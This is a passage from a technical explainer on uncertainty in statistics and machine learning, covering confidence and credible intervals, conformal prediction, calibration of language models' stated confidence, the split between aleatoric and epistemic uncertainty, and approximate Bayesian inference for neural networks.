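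A frequentist can also make use of the gap between the draws. *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (2026) points out that the gap is ancillary, meaning its distribution doesn't depend on θ. Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, uses this to forecast whether an interval covers θ. Among samples with a gap of 0.25, the span covers θ a third of the time, whatever θ is, so a frequentist can forecast 33% without a prior. In Lee's simulations, forecasts based on the gap had an average squared error of about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50% and 0.50 for always stating that the interval covers θ. This answers the submarine example well, but Lee admits that most real problems have no quantity like the gap, for which coverage is the same at every θ. Without one, a frequentist who wants a better forecast than the stated confidence level needs something like a prior.

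A credible interval can also mislead. Suppose someone measures θ once with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve of variance 1, and their prior for θ is a bell curve of variance 1 centred on zero. Their 95% credible interval is half the reading, plus or minus 1.39. If θ is 0, the interval contains it in 99% of repeated measurements, but if θ is 3, in only 41%. Averaged over values of θ, the rate is 95% only if those values follow the prior.

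### When the two kinds of interval agree

With enough data the difference often disappears. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the usual 95% confidence interval for the coin's probability of heads and the 95% credible interval from a uniform prior both run from about 67% to 73%.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives general conditions under which a 95% credible interval becomes approximately a 95% confidence interval as records accumulate. The records must be independent draws from one of the hypotheses, and the number of parameters must stay fixed as the number of records grows. The likelihood must vary smoothly with the parameters, and any small change in the parameters must change the predictions. With enough data, it must be possible to distinguish the true parameters from distant ones, and the prior must have a positive, continuous density around the true parameters. Under these conditions,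 the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the same spread as that estimate has over repeated samples.

The machine that draws numbers around θ fails the smoothness condition because the likelihood drops abruptly to zero when θ is more than 0.5 from a draw. With a flat prior, the posterior for θ stays flat however many numbers the machine draws.

Neural networks break several of the conditions. They often have more weights than training records, and their designers add weights when they get more data. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so there is no single true setting of the weights. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting any prediction. The network may also be unable to represent the process that generated the data, which is called misspecification.

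More data doesn't correct misspecification. Suppose a clerk enters each of the 1,000 coin tosses twice, and the model treats the 2,000 entries as independent. The posterior is still a bell curve with the right centre, but it is too narrow by a factor of 1.4, and the 95% credible interval covers the true value only about 83% of the time. Both figures would be the same if the clerk entered a million tosses twice each.

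### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, puts an interval or a set of labels around a prediction without quantifying uncertainty about the model's weights. Its guarantee requires neither a prior nor a correct model. The most common version is split conformal prediction.

Suppose the hospital has trained a network to predict length of stay and wants intervals that contain the actual stay 90% of the time. It holds out 99 patients from training as calibration data. For each patient it computes a score, here the number of days between the forecast and the actual stay. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 3.2 days, the hospital reports an interval from 1.8 to 8.2 days for a new patient with a forecast of five days.

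The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient and the 99 calibration patients are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores (ignoring ties). The interval contains the actual stay if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. With n calibration patients and an error rate of α, the cutoff is the calibration score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With eight patients and the same 10% error rate, the position would be nine, but there are only eight scores, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

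For labels, a common score is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of asthma and 5% of everything else combined, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure".

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) emphasises that the guarantee holds even if the model fits very badly and the sample is small. The intervals are wide when the model is bad. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) notes that scores made of random noise would still give valid sets, though useless ones.

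The score can also come from a Bayesian model. Angelopoulos and Bates use the posterior predictive density, so the set contains the outcomes with the highest density under the model. These sets have the required coverage even if the model is wrong, and if it is right, then under some technical conditions they are the smallest on average among sets with that coverage. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise treats the two methods as complementary, because the Bayesian model makes the sets more precise and the conformal step protects against misspecification.

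### Coverage on average and coverage for one patient

The 90% is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the prediction sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90%. At the hospital, an interval of plus or minus 3.2 days may likewise be too wide for routine operations and far too narrow for complicated ones.

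Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every input. No method can guarantee this in general without assumptions about the data, since the hospital may never have seen another patient with exactly the same record. The hospital can calibrate separately for a few groups, such as routine and complicated operations, if it has enough calibration patients in each. It can also divide each error by an estimate of how hard the case is, which widens the intervals for hard cases. This helps if the estimate is good, but it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each kind of patient.

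The guarantee also depends on the data source staying the same. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies exchangeability as the key assumption behind the promised coverage. Suppose the hospital calibrates in summer, and in winter the network's errors still follow a bell curve, but one twice as wide. The interval of plus or minus 3.2 days then covers only about 59% of stays. The intervals are the same width as before, so the hospital will notice the problem only by comparing them with winter patients' actual stays. If only the mix of patients changes, and the hospital knows how much more or less common each kind has become, it can correct for the change by reweighting the calibration patients.

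### One calibration set

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. The hospital has only one, and its 90th smallest score may happen to be low or high. Vovk showed that with 99 calibration patients and continuous scores, the long-run coverage follows a Beta(90,10) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 90%, but coverage usually falls between 84% and 95%, and it is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets. With 1,000 patients, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%.

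Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, think the usual guarantee leaves out this variation. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who describes an astronaut who wants to know the chance that this spacecraft will last, not the average lifetime of an imaginary population of spacecraft.

Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under a curve from a few of its points. It starts with a prior over curves, updates it on the known points and gives a distribution for the area. Snell and Griffiths apply this to the expected loss on future cases. If we plotted all possible future losses, from smallest to largest, against the share of cases at or below each one, the area under the curve would be the expected loss. Each calibration loss is the height of one point on this curve. We don't know how far along the curve that point lies, or the curve's shape between points.

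To deal with the curve between points, Snell and Griffiths assume the worst case, in which it jumps immediately to the height of the next point. After the last point, it jumps to B, the largest possible loss. This removes the need for a prior over curves. For the positions of the points, they use an older result about random samples. The n points divide the horizontal axis into n + 1 gaps, and if the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, every way of dividing it is equally likely, whatever that distribution is. This is the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution. An upper bound on the expected loss is then

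L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where ℓ₍₁₎ to ℓ₍ₙ₎ are the sorted calibration losses and U₁ to Uₙ₊₁ are the random gaps. A computer can draw many sets of gaps and show how L⁺ varies.

Each gap has an average size of 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is the sum of the calibration losses and B, divided by n + 1. Ordinary conformal methods choose the least cautious threshold for which this mean is at most α. Snell and Griffiths instead choose the least cautious threshold for which L⁺ is at most α with 95% probability. In the hospital example, this means using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

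They compared the rules on 10,000 simulated calibration sets, with ten losses each and a target risk of 0.4, and on 10,000 random splits of MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. For the photographs, the loss is the share of a photograph's correct labels that the predicted set misses. The ordinary rule was conformal risk control, which extends split conformal prediction to losses other than a simple miss. On the photographs they also tested risk-controlling prediction sets, an existing frequentist method that allows for variation between calibration sets.

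| Rule | Simulated sets with risk above target | Photograph splits with risk above target | Average labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 20.92% | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | not tested | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths, 95% | 0.11% | 5.11% | 3.04 |

Conformal risk control met its guarantee in the simulation, with an average risk of 0.336. Snell and Griffiths' rule was more conservative than necessary, with an average risk of 0.176 and a failure rate far below the 5% it allowed. On the photographs, its failure rate was close to 5%, and it included about a tenth of a label more per photograph.

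Their result is useful, but how Bayesian it is seems debatable. In the hospital example, a frequentist can get the 95th smallest score directly from Vovk's distribution, and would read the 95% as a share of calibration sets. The result about the gaps also describes repeated samples, but Snell and Griffiths apply it after seeing the losses. This resembles the step from "the span covers θ half the time" to "this span has a 50% chance of covering θ". A hospital that already knew roughly how its errors were distributed would not consider every division of the axis equally likely. The method also requires future data to come from the same source as the calibration data, a limit that Snell and Griffiths acknowledge and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out.

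### Calibrated forecasts

"Calibration" also names a property of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients come back. A forecaster who says 20% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but is no help in deciding whom to call after discharge. Another forecaster says 50% for a quarter of the patients and 10% for the rest, and is right about both rates. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups forecasts by their stated probability and averages the gaps between stated and observed rates. It is zero for both forecasters. The Brier score is the average squared loss of a probability forecast, so lower is better. It is 0.16 for the first forecaster and 0.13 for the second.

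The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on knowledge as well as calibration. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. Someone who is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident but scores 0.10.

### Language models' confidence

A language model's confidence can be read from the probabilities it gives to tokens or from a statement such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that either can be well calibrated when the other is not. They looked at the public reports for nine recent model families and versions, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

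Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, tend to have well-calibrated probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this for the meanings of answers as well as for individual tokens, even in models with a billion parameters or fewer. Further training often made calibration worse. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one that had also been trained on preferences between answers. This fits the theory, because the first two were trained with log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, while the preference objective doesn't. Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering.

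Stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 four-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which now have successors. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing and stating 25% confidence. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

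ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but part of the difference is accuracy. Their separate comparison of average confidence with accuracy shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, even though it had the best score. Flash-Lite's problem was clearly miscalibration, since it was severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and about exact words in books.

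A model's stated confidence can also differ from the confidence estimate encoded in its internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that gave well-calibrated estimates of whether an answer was correct. Stated confidence followed another direction, nearly perpendicular to the first. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error.

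### Is the number a belief?

A token probability is a forecast of text. If most people who write about a topic repeat a myth, a model that predicts their writing well should give the myth a high probability. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that beliefs concern whole propositions, while these probabilities concern the next token. The same proposition can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one wording also depends on style.

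A language model's stated probability is also text, and the model can learn to produce suitable numbers by imitating careful writers. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual methods may not measure them. These methods are asking the model for a number, repeating a question to see how often its answer changes, and reading the probability it assigns to a token such as "True".

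Good calibration doesn't show that a model's reported probability expresses a belief. If 20% of patients have a disease, a forecaster can be calibrated by saying 20% for every patient, which requires no belief about any of them. On the betting account of belief, the better test is whether the model's behavior fits the probability it reports.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran such a test on diagnosis tasks. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all of the model's information about the condition, adding the decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis based on that probability. It did improve them, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy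 was small for the strongest models.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. They inferred a single number for each case from a model's responses to some of the prompts, then used it to predict the model's other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference, and stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the inferred number.

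This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability reflects something that also guides its decisions, at least in simple yes-or-no problems. Anyone who defines beliefs by their role in behaviour can reasonably call it a belief, even if it is inaccurate or doesn't exactly obey the rules of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in probabilities estimated from models' internal activity, and treats coherence as a matter of degree. Smolin and Wilder also found that the stated probability changes as a model reasons, so the belief may belong to one conversation rather than to the trained weights. None of this shows that training produced a posterior over hypotheses, since a single function can output consistent probabilities and decisions.

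## Telling noise from ignorance

A probability can guide a learner's decisions without showing why the learner is uncertain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who doesn't know Swahili may say 50% in both cases, but they could look up the meaning of the word and not the result of the toss.

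Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric (noise) when it would remain even if the learner knew the right hypothesis, and epistemic (ignorance) when it comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right.

A single forecast combines uncertainty from noise with uncertainty from ignorance. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a coin. If both put the chance of heads at 50%, the averaged forecast is 50%, and finding out which one is right wouldn't change it. If one hypothesis is that the coin has two heads and the other is that it has two tails, the averaged forecast is again 50%, but finding out which one is right would tell the learner how the next toss will land.

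### The entropy decomposition

The posterior keeps the difference between noise and ignorance, and entropy can measure it. The entropy of a forecast is its expected log loss if its probabilities are right. For a coin with probability p of heads, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is ln 2, or 0.693, when p is 50%, 0.325 when p is 90%, and 0 when the outcome is certain.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast. If someone told the learner which hypothesis was right, the learner would still expect some log loss. Before being told, the learner can work out this remaining loss by averaging the entropies of the separate hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the posterior. The difference between the two figures is the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis:

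total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

On the usual reading, which Yarin Gal introduced in 2016, the expected entropy measures noise and the mutual information measures ignorance.

| Hypotheses about a yes-or-no outcome | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both at 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two, at 0% and 100%, equally weighted | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
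| Every probability from 0% to 100%, uniform prior | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| The hospital's three settings, at 62%, 70% and 78% | 0.611 | 0.603 | 0.008 |

The last row shows the learner that gave its 70% setting a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each. Learning which setting is right would reduce its expected log loss by only about 1%, even though a doctor might think the range from 62% to 78% is wide. An ordinary network has just one parameter setting, so under the formula, all its uncertainty counts as noise.

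### The part that more data removes

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty differently, as the part that more data removes. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal wrote in 2017 that it "can be explained away given enough data". This definition fits coins well. After n tosses of a coin that can land either way, the mutual information is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 1,000, while the expected entropy approaches the coin's own entropy. The distinction is also useful in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. The program does better to choose examples with high epistemic uncertainty than examples with noisy labels.

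Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the definition but ask what "reducible" means. Suppose that half the patients with three earlier admissions live alone, and that 90% of those come back, compared with 50% of the others. If the hospital starts recording who lives alone, the expected entropy for this group falls from 0.611 to 0.509, which more records of the old type could not have achieved. But the new formula has more parameters, so the hospital is at first more ignorant about their values. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that noise and ignorance depend on the choice of inputs, hypotheses and data source.

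The mutual information is also only the learner's estimate of how much entropy the data will remove. For a coin with a uniform prior, it is 0.193. If the coin is fair, the total entropy will still be 0.693 after a million tosses, so the data will not have reduced it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found in simple simulations that this estimate can be far off when data are scarce.

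### Young's counterexample

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. In Young's example, an input X is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is a fair coin toss when X = 0, whatever J is, and equals J when X = 1. Every training record has X = 0, but the learner has to predict the label at X = 1.

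The training records carry no information about J, so the forecast is still 50% after a million of them. Anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty, so the expected entropy is 0 and the mutual information is ln 2. More records at X = 0 leave it at ln 2, but one record at X = 1 reduces it to zero. The hospital's two rules that differ only about children are a similar case. If one of them is always right, a single child's outcome would show which.

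No classification of uncertainty can therefore satisfy both commitments. If epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information, all the uncertainty in the example is epistemic. If epistemic uncertainty is what more training data removes, none of the uncertainty in the example is epistemic, so it would all have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when J is known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data collected in some other way.

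The contradiction is exact only when no training record has X = 1, but it nearly holds when such records are rare. Suppose the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. The mutual information starts at 0.368, and ten records at X = 1 reduce it to below 0.007 on average. But if only one training record in a thousand has X = 1, at least a quarter of the initial 0.368 remains on average after 780 training records.

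More data can even increase the mutual information. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight. Knowing how the first landed wouldn't help us predict the second. If we then learn that the coins match, knowing the first would tell us the second, so the mutual information rises from 0 to ln 2. We are as uncertain about the second coin as before, but that uncertainty is now ignorance instead of noise. Young measured a similar but smaller effect in a Gaussian-process example with two hypotheses that agree within the range of the training inputs and differ outside it. At a point outside the range, the average mutual information rose from 0.0115 with two records to 0.0145 with 32.

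One could object that nobody takes the definition so literally, and that "reducible" just means reducible by some data or other. Young replies that people build the literal version into their tools. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and some papers validate a measure by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. Young's criticism of these practices seems fair, but the definition is fairly easy to fix by specifying which data one means. Bickford Smith and colleagues had already defined reducible uncertainty relative to a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data.

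### Why ensemble members disagree

Few people compute the mutual information from an exact posterior over a network's weights. Many instead train a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starts, and put the members' forecasts into the entropy formula as if each member were a hypothesis. Young argues that the result reflects the training procedure more than the learner's ignorance, and proves this in two settings.

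In one setup, each network trains on many problems of the same type, each with its own hidden J. Because J varies, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss at X = 1 is 50%. All well-trained members therefore forecast 50%, and their disagreement vanishes. In the version with 90% matches, about half the members of an ensemble that sampled the posterior would forecast 10% and half would forecast 90%. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on that version, where the true mutual information is 0.368. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

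The other setting is a linear model with more weights than records. Suppose it has two weights, and the second input is 0 in every training record. Training never changes the second weight, so it keeps its random starting value in each ensemble member. For a new patient whose second input is 1, the members' forecasts vary exactly as much as those starting values. Doubling the spread of the starting values quadruples the variance of the forecasts, although the data are the same. Young tested the general formula with 60 weights, 20 records and ensembles of 256 members, and the formula's median error was 1.9%. The ensemble's variance equalled the true posterior variance only when the spread of the starting weights equalled the spread of the prior.

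In this linear case, a programmer who deliberately draws the starting weights from a prior gets the right answer, but most programmers choose starting weights that make training work well. Practical ensembles fall somewhere between Young's two settings, so the theorems show how disagreement can mislead but not how far off it usually is.

### Agents that can ask questions

*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, a position paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), argues that noise and ignorance can't be cleanly separated, and that the distinction is especially unsuitable for conversational language models.

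They argue in part that researchers define ignorance in incompatible ways. If only two hypotheses remain, one putting the probability at 0% and the other at 100%, the mutual information is as high as it can be. Researchers who measure ignorance by the number of remaining hypotheses would call it nearly minimal. For those who measure it by distance from the training data, the answer depends on what those data were.

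Researchers also define noise differently. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, some researchers count the leftover error as noise because no straight line can remove it, while others count it as ignorance because a better class of models could.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of noise and ignorance had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is strong evidence against the estimators, but not against the distinction itself, since noise and ignorance are completely separate in the coin examples.

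Kirchhof and colleagues make a different argument about agents. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. From the question alone, the best the agent can do is spread its probability over several dates, which looks like noise. But the agent can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty is reducible unless the user doesn't know. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries are ambiguous.

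They instead propose research on detecting what the user has left unclear, asking useful follow-up questions, and explaining the remaining uncertainty in words, including the possible answers and what would decide between them. They accept that the older terms are still useful in training, for example when choosing which examples to label, and that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on the uncertainty.

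Young's three-part division works fairly well for the film question. One reply from the user will reveal which country they mean, while more training text won't, so the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible. Deciding which mechanisms to count is harder, because an agent may be able to search, ask or wait, and its options can change during the conversation.

### Deriving the two terms from a loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend the decomposition by deriving it from something more basic. The ordinary risk takes outcomes from the world and scores the model's forecast against them. Their subjective risk takes outcomes from the model and scores the true probabilities against them, so it is high when the model expects things that rarely happen. Averaged over the hypotheses, it splits into three terms:

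expected subjective risk = bias + epistemic term + aleatoric term.

With log loss, the epistemic term is the mutual information, the aleatoric term is the expected entropy, and the bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the averaged forecast to the true probabilities. Suppose the hospital's three settings forecast 62%, 70% and 78% for a patient whose true chance of returning is 50%. The bias is then 0.082, the epistemic term 0.008 and the aleatoric term 0.603. With squared loss, the same derivation makes the epistemic term the variance of the three forecasts, which is 0.003, and gives a bias of 0.040 and an aleatoric term of 0.207. Several seemingly different measures are therefore the same decomposition under different losses.

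The labels also depend on what the hospital plans to deploy. If it will install one of the three settings at random, the disagreement among them is uncertainty about which one it will get, so it counts as epistemic. If it will use the averaged forecast, the same disagreement becomes part of that forecast's entropy, which is conventionally called aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues conclude that no formula is epistemic in itself.

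The derivation is a good answer to the complaint that the measures are arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Young's objection to the definition. It doesn't cover what uncertainty more data would remove, and in Young's example the mutual information stays at ln 2 however many records arrive at X = 0. The learner also can't compute the bias, because that requires the true probabilities. In the hospital example, the bias is about ten times the epistemic term. Alamri and colleagues treat it as a check against reality, not as a kind of uncertainty.

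### Excess risk

A frequentist has no posterior to put into the entropy formula. One substitute for epistemic uncertainty is the excess risk, which is how much a model's expected loss for a given kind of patient exceeds that of the best possible forecast. If a model forecasts 70% for patients of whom 50% come back, its excess log loss is 0.087. Excess risk needs no prior, and it includes the bias. One way to estimate it is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors on held-out records.

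The hospital can observe a forecast's loss but not how much of that loss is noise. Two independent answers for each case would help. Suppose a network forecasts a 50% chance of disease for each of many scans, and two doctors label every scan separately. If the doctors agree only half the time, their labels are like coin tosses. If they always agree, the scans contained the answer and the network missed it.

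*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) turns this idea into a training method. The network learns to predict both answers, and if its forecast of the second changes when it is given the first, it hadn't learned the true probability. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) also uses repeated labels. It guarantees that the estimated noise is right on average over the inputs that get the same prediction, without assumptions about the data's distribution. But the hospital can't collect two independent outcomes for the same discharge, because a patient goes home from a particular stay only once.

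### Retraining on resampled data

Another substitute is how much the forecast would change if the hospital had drawn a different training set. The hospital has only one, but it can imitate others with the bootstrap, which gives the records new random weights, retrains the model and repeats this many times. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the resulting forecasts into the entropy formula. They prove that, under conditions that include those of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the result approaches the Bayesian mutual information with enough data.

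With little data, the bootstrap and the Bayesian posterior can differ greatly. After three heads in three tosses, every reweighted dataset contains only heads, so every retrained model predicts heads with certainty and the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is zero. The posterior from a uniform prior gives a mutual information of 0.084 nats between the next toss and the coin's bias.

Jain and Bates also trained networks on everyday photographs, skin lesions and news articles, and divided the bootstrap's estimate into a part due to randomness in training and a part due to reweighting the data. The reweighting part was typically 21% to 55% as large as the training part. Disagreement among the members of an ordinary deep ensemble was 83% to 94% as large as the training part and ranked the test cases in a similar order. They conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic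 uncertainty.

Jain and Bates view ensembles more favourably than Young does, but their evidence is weaker on the point in dispute. They compare an ensemble with another estimate based on retraining, while Young compares it with a known true value. Jain and Bates also concede that networks may not meet the conditions of their theorem. Randomness in training is an odd measure of ignorance about patients, since the hospital can average it away by training more networks, without seeing another patient.

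Retraining also can't reveal an error that all the retrained models share. Suppose the youngest and oldest patients often come back, those in between rarely do, and the hospital fits a straight line. Every resampled dataset gives nearly the same flat line, so the models agree closely and the hospital mistakes the curve for noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman report the same problem in neural networks in their 2025 position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on artificial data in which part of the curve varied rapidly and had almost no noise. The networks smoothed over that part, and the ensemble estimated high noise and low ignorance there.

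Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. Their criticism applies to Bayesian methods too, because a posterior over straight lines narrows even when the truth is a curve. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that the spread of a calibrated model can't include bias, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally.

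Neither substitute works in Young's example. There are no held-out records at X = 1 on which to measure the excess risk, and resampling the records at X = 0 never produces one at X = 1. The retrained models' forecasts at X = 1 depend on their starting weights and other details of training. A Bayesian learner reports ln 2 there, but only because its prior gave the two values of J equal weight. With weights of 90% and 10%, it would report 0.325, and records at X = 0 could not be used to tell which prior was better.

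## Averaging over many neural networks

A learner can average over the two values of J by hand, but a neural network has thousands or billions of weights, and nobody can compute the average over them exactly. Researchers approximate it in several ways, each of which represents a different distribution.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For any single setting of a network's weights, the prior times the likelihood is easy to compute by running the network on the training records. The hard part of Bayes' rule is dividing by the marginal likelihood, which is the integral of this product over all settings. This integral has a simple formula for the coin and for a linear model with Gaussian prior and noise. A network's output isn't linear in its weights, and its integral generally has no such formula.

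Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior doesn't work either. Suppose that on 1,000 records a typical draw has an average log loss of 0.69, no better than always forecasting 50%, while a well-trained network has 0.50. The trained network's likelihood is then higher by a factor of e^190, or about 10^82. A tiny region of good settings can therefore dominate the integral, but random draws would almost never land in it.

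There are also many such regions. Swapping hidden units doesn't change the function, so in a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, almost every setting of the weights has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, equivalent copies. The copies make identical predictions, so missing most of them does no harm. But networks in other regions may fit the training records equally well and disagree about new patients, and an average that misses those regions will give overconfident predictions.

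### Fitting a bell curve

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. After three heads in three tosses, the posterior over the coin's log-odds peaks at 1.39, or θ = 0.8. The matching bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.12. It gives an 11% probability that the coin favours tails and a 75% probability of heads on the next toss. The exact values are 6% and 80%. The method fails when applied to θ itself, because the density is still rising at the edge of the range, θ = 1.

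The Laplace approximation starts from already trained weights, so it takes fairly little computation. It describes uncertainty only around those weights. The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which means more than 10^14 entries for a network with 11 million weights, so people usually keep only part of the matrix or apply the method to a few layers.

Variational inference instead chooses a family of simple distributions and searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. That divergence contains the unknown marginal likelihood, but the marginal likelihood is the same for every q. It is therefore enough to maximise

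average log likelihood under q − divergence from q to the prior,

which a computer can estimate. The usual family gives each weight its own independent bell curve, an assumption known as mean-field.

Mean-field approximations treat the weights as independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a model predicts a patient's length of stay from two test results, with one weight for each, and both results equal 1 in all ten training records. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The records narrow down the sum of the weights but not their difference, so in the exact posterior the sum has a variance of 0.10 and the difference keeps its prior variance of 2. The best mean-field approximation gives both a variance of 0.18. Excluding noise, its predictive variance is almost twice the exact value for a new patient whose results are both 1, and 11 times too small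 for a patient whose results are 1 and −1.

Mean-field inference can overstate uncertainty as well as understate it, though textbooks usually warn only of understatement. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight, mean-field inference never understates the average predictive variance over the training inputs and can greatly overstate it. The hospital would therefore get predictions that are too uncertain for familiar patients and too certain for unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what it would want.

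In wide networks, the mean-field approximation can stop depending on the data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, analyse linear networks with one hidden layer. In the best mean-field approximation, at most one hidden unit departs from its prior mean, and beyond a certain width none does. The predictions then approach those of the prior, although the exact posterior for the same network still depends on the data. Giving the data extra weight can restore either the right average prediction or the right variance, but the two require different amounts as the network widens, so no schedule of the kind they study restores both.

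### Sampling with a Markov chain

Markov chain sampling takes a random walk through the hypotheses in which the share of time spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. It doesn't fix the shape of the posterior in advance. In a simple version, the walk starts at some hypothesis and repeatedly proposes a random move. It accepts any move that raises the prior times the likelihood, and accepts other moves with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. After three heads, a walk at θ = 0.5 always accepts a move to 0.9, because the likelihood rises from 0.125 to 0.729. A walk at 0.9 accepts the reverse move only 17% of the time. The marginal likelihood cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't have to be computed.

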